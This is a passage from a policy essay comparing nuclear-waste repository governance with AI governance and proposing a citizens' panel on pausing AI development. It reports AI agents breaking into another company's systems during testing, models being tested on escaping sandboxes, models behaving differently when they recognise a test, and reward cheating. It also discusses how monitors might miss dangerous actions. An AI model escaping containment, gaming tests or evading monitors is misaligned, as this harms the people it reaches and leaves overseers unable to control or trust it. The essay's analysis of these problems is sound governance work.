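In Sweden, SSM could calculate the radiation dose people would receive if every canister had already failed when the repository closed, which put an upper limit on the possible harm. Specialists' predictions of what would happen if every AI safeguard failed would range from limited damage to human extinction.

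AI also has no natural analogue, since nothing like an advanced model has existed long enough to show how one behaves over time. Incidents and tests provide some evidence instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed-off environments where they test models. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. Like the copper samples from Äspö, and unlike a billion-year-old ore deposit, such evidence comes from short trials under particular conditions. It is also about today's models, and the next one may behave differently.

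Spent fuel changes slowly and predictably, so a panel's briefing on it will still be accurate a year later. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, defined "Critical" capability as the level that could create unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. Sixteen months later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were reaching that level in cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting its safety rules. CoRWM took nearly twice as long, about 30 months, to get from its first meetings to its recommendations.

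### A poor substitute for the millisievert

Explaining a dose to the public was possible because regulators shared a unit and had an estimate of how much harm each unit does. OpenAI wants to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

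perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives each correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions, but perplexity also depends on how the model divides the text into tokens. Suppose one model divides a sentence into 6 tokens and gives each a one-in-four chance, while another divides it into 12 and gives each a one-in-two chance. Both give the whole sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096, yet their perplexities are 4 and 2.

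According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI published. A lay reader could not judge how much harm a model could do even from a verified value, so a panel would need a description of the tasks the model can carry out.

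### Which conditions AI meets

Values dialogues probably transfer best, because people can discuss who may impose a risk on others without knowing what the next AI model can do. However, support for a pause may depend on whether someone expects safety research to make progress during it. Canadians complained when organisers kept energy policy out of the 2004 dialogue, and participants in a panel on AI would have reason to object if it left out jobs. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* calls the leading developers' safety agenda comparatively narrow. It found that the expected effect on jobs changed how strictly people across the political spectrum wanted to regulate AI at work.

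Scoring options works only if the options stay stable while people assess them. Canada's nine assessors spent several months scoring three methods for managing nuclear waste, and the methods barely changed in that time. In a similar exercise on AI, a new model could make the scores out of date before a panel had discussed how to weight them. Break-even calculations are more robust, because participants can change a figure and immediately see whether the decision changes.

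Arranging the questioning of specialists should be easier for AI than it was for CoRWM, which struggled to find opponents of disposal. AI has many outspoken critics, some from inside the companies. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Evidence is harder to obtain. The KTH researchers could test copper in their own flasks, but an outside critic cannot examine an unreleased model or its training records without the company's permission.

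In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. This would help, but Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company if the developers hire them and define the thresholds they apply. Swedish critics received money that reactor owners had to pay by law, and a court could question SKB about the critics' claims. An equivalent for AI would be a levy on developers. A public body would choose which critics to fund and require the developers to answer them.

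Reliance on a regulator is harder to reproduce for AI. STUK had supervised Finnish reactors for decades before Eurajoki accepted its judgment on the repository, whereas much AI safety testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, but it would start without a track record and would have been created by the companies it sets standards for. Majorities in all 11 countries in the Social Europe survey, however, favoured an independent authority. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over industry and the federal government to deal with AI guardrails.

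Deciding in steps depends on being able to reverse earlier steps. OpenAI can hold back a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or switch off one that runs on its own computers. But nobody can recall published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may have copied them. Publishing weights is therefore harder to reverse than closing a nuclear waste repository, since later generations could still dig out the waste at great expense. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so the power to stop also has to apply before release.

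AI has no host community that can refuse it. A town can reject a data centre, the building that houses the computers, but the developer can train the same model elsewhere. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, interprets American votes on data centres as support for a pause on AI itself. But some voters may only have disliked the building, and their votes are hard to distinguish from those of people who want a pause.

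Competition makes waiting harder too. No country fell behind a rival by leaving its spent fuel in storage, but an AI developer that pauses may lose its lead. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters need one another to catch a stag but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others will stay. Suppose that a shared pause is worth 3 points to each developer, racing is worth 1 whatever the other does, and pausing alone is worth 0. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is better when:

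3q > 1, which means q > 1/3.

Inspection can raise q, so a panel could usefully ask what inspectors would be able to see.

### Safety cases for AI training

AI developers have begun to write safety cases of their own. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

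A waste repository may be a closer comparison for AI than an aircraft or a reactor, though OpenAI did not use it. Engineers can learn from many years of flights and reactor operation, but they cannot test a repository over its full life.

| | Swedish repository | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | Risk stays below one in a million a year | Safeguards are sufficient to continue a training run |
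| Who sets the standard | The regulator | The developer |
| Who reviews the case | The regulator, outside experts and a court | Senior managers, each with a veto |
| What the case covers | The repository after closure, for up to a million years | Reinforcement learning, not deployment |

Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor them live with a system that can pause a run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes the managers' vetoes and adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public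 release.

An internal veto is useful because managers can act within hours and see results that outsiders don't. But SKB had also reviewed its own canister for decades before a court identified uncertainties that the company had not fully accounted for. The blogger thezvi thought fully implementing the guidelines would greatly improve current practice, but might still not be enough.

An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, whereas copper corrodes the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. OpenAI therefore wants developers to track how often this happens and to set levels above which further progress is blocked.

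*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), an independent study from the University of York, limits a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A repository has one site, one design and a known inventory, while a general-purpose model has many users with different aims. Evidence that a training run was safe does not establish that each later use will be safe.

### Three weekends on a pause

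A government might ask a panel of 40 people whether the law should make developers pause once a model reaches a stated level, until an outside body confirms that they can monitor it. The level could be "Critical" in AI self-improvement, one of the categories OpenAI tracks. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports the company's position that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet and that any decision to pursue it must depend on "informed democratic choices". The panel should use a fixed, dated definition of "Critical", because OpenAI can change its own.

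Recruiters would need to include both supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development. A September 2026 poll in six countries found that 45 to 51 per cent supported a pause and 31 to 40 per cent wanted development to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report. A panel of 40 might therefore have about 19 supporters, 14 opponents and 7 undecided members. But the wording of the recruitment question would affect who counted as a supporter. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded American polls in which 55 to 77 per cent thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

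| Weekend | Borrowed technique | What participants would see and do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values dialogue | Rate three policies (no required pause, a pause at the stated level, a halt now) and discuss who gains and loses under each | Organisers exclude jobs or make one policy look moderate |
| 2 | Questioning specialists; funded critics | Question a developer, a former employee, an outside evaluator and a sceptic about severe risk; read the critics' notes on the briefing | Only the developer has seen the key test results |
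| 3 | Break-even sums; decisions in steps | Change the figures in a calculation; write conditions for starting, extending and ending a pause | A model reaches the level before the panel reports |

Two weeks between the panel's weekend meetings would give specialists time to answer follow-up questions and still let the panel finish in about a month. The International AI Safety Report could serve as background reading because, according to Transformer's interview with the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, it makes no specific policy recommendations.

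Before the second weekend, every specialist would answer the same question in writing, such as how likely a model at this level is to contribute to 1,000 deaths within five years if nobody pauses. Each would also name a result that would change their mind. Their estimates would then describe the same event, even if they might still differ a hundredfold.

The calculation for the third weekend can be short. Suppose that a six-month pause costs 20 billion dollars in delayed benefits, a serious accident would cost 1,000 billion, and the pause would cut the chance of that accident by a fifth. These figures are invented. If p is the chance of an accident without a pause, pausing is worthwhile when:

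p × 0.2 × 1,000 > 20, which means p > 10 per cent.

If the pause would halve the chance, it is worthwhile as long as p exceeds 4 per cent. If rivals carry on and the pause cuts the chance by just 2 per cent, it is not worthwhile at any value of p. The panel would therefore have good reason to spend less time on specialists' estimates of p and more on what researchers could achieve in six months and whether other developers would also stop.

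Some participants may object to the calculation. Someone who thinks extinction is possible may refuse to put a price on it, and someone who expects AI to save many lives may object to treating delay as only a financial cost. Facilitators should record these objections separately instead of averaging them into the result.

The panel could also choose the test that ends a pause. For example, outside evaluators might stage dangerous actions and count how many the developer's monitoring system misses. If it catches all of 300 randomly chosen actions, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of actions of that kind, because a system that missed 1 per cent would catch all 300 only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Participants can decide whether missing 1 per cent is acceptable without knowing how the system works. But the result applies only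 to the kinds of action that were staged, and a more capable model might misbehave in other ways, much as a four-week test may not detect cracks that take decades to form in copper.

With only 40 people, the panel's vote would be a poor measure of national opinion, because chance alone could shift the result by about 15 percentage points either way. The government would learn more from the panel's reasons and conditions. Ministers could still drop the conditions, as they dropped CoRWM's phrase about the present state of knowledge. That would be harder if the panel specified which test result should end the pause and which change in capabilities should bring its members back, as in Frazier's proposal.

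Ministers should also state before the panel's first weekend what they will do with its answer, as Ontario Power Generation did before the Saugeen Ojibway Nation's vote. A panel on AI needs this commitment because its 40 members, unlike a community asked to host nuclear waste, could not refuse a site if the government ignored them.
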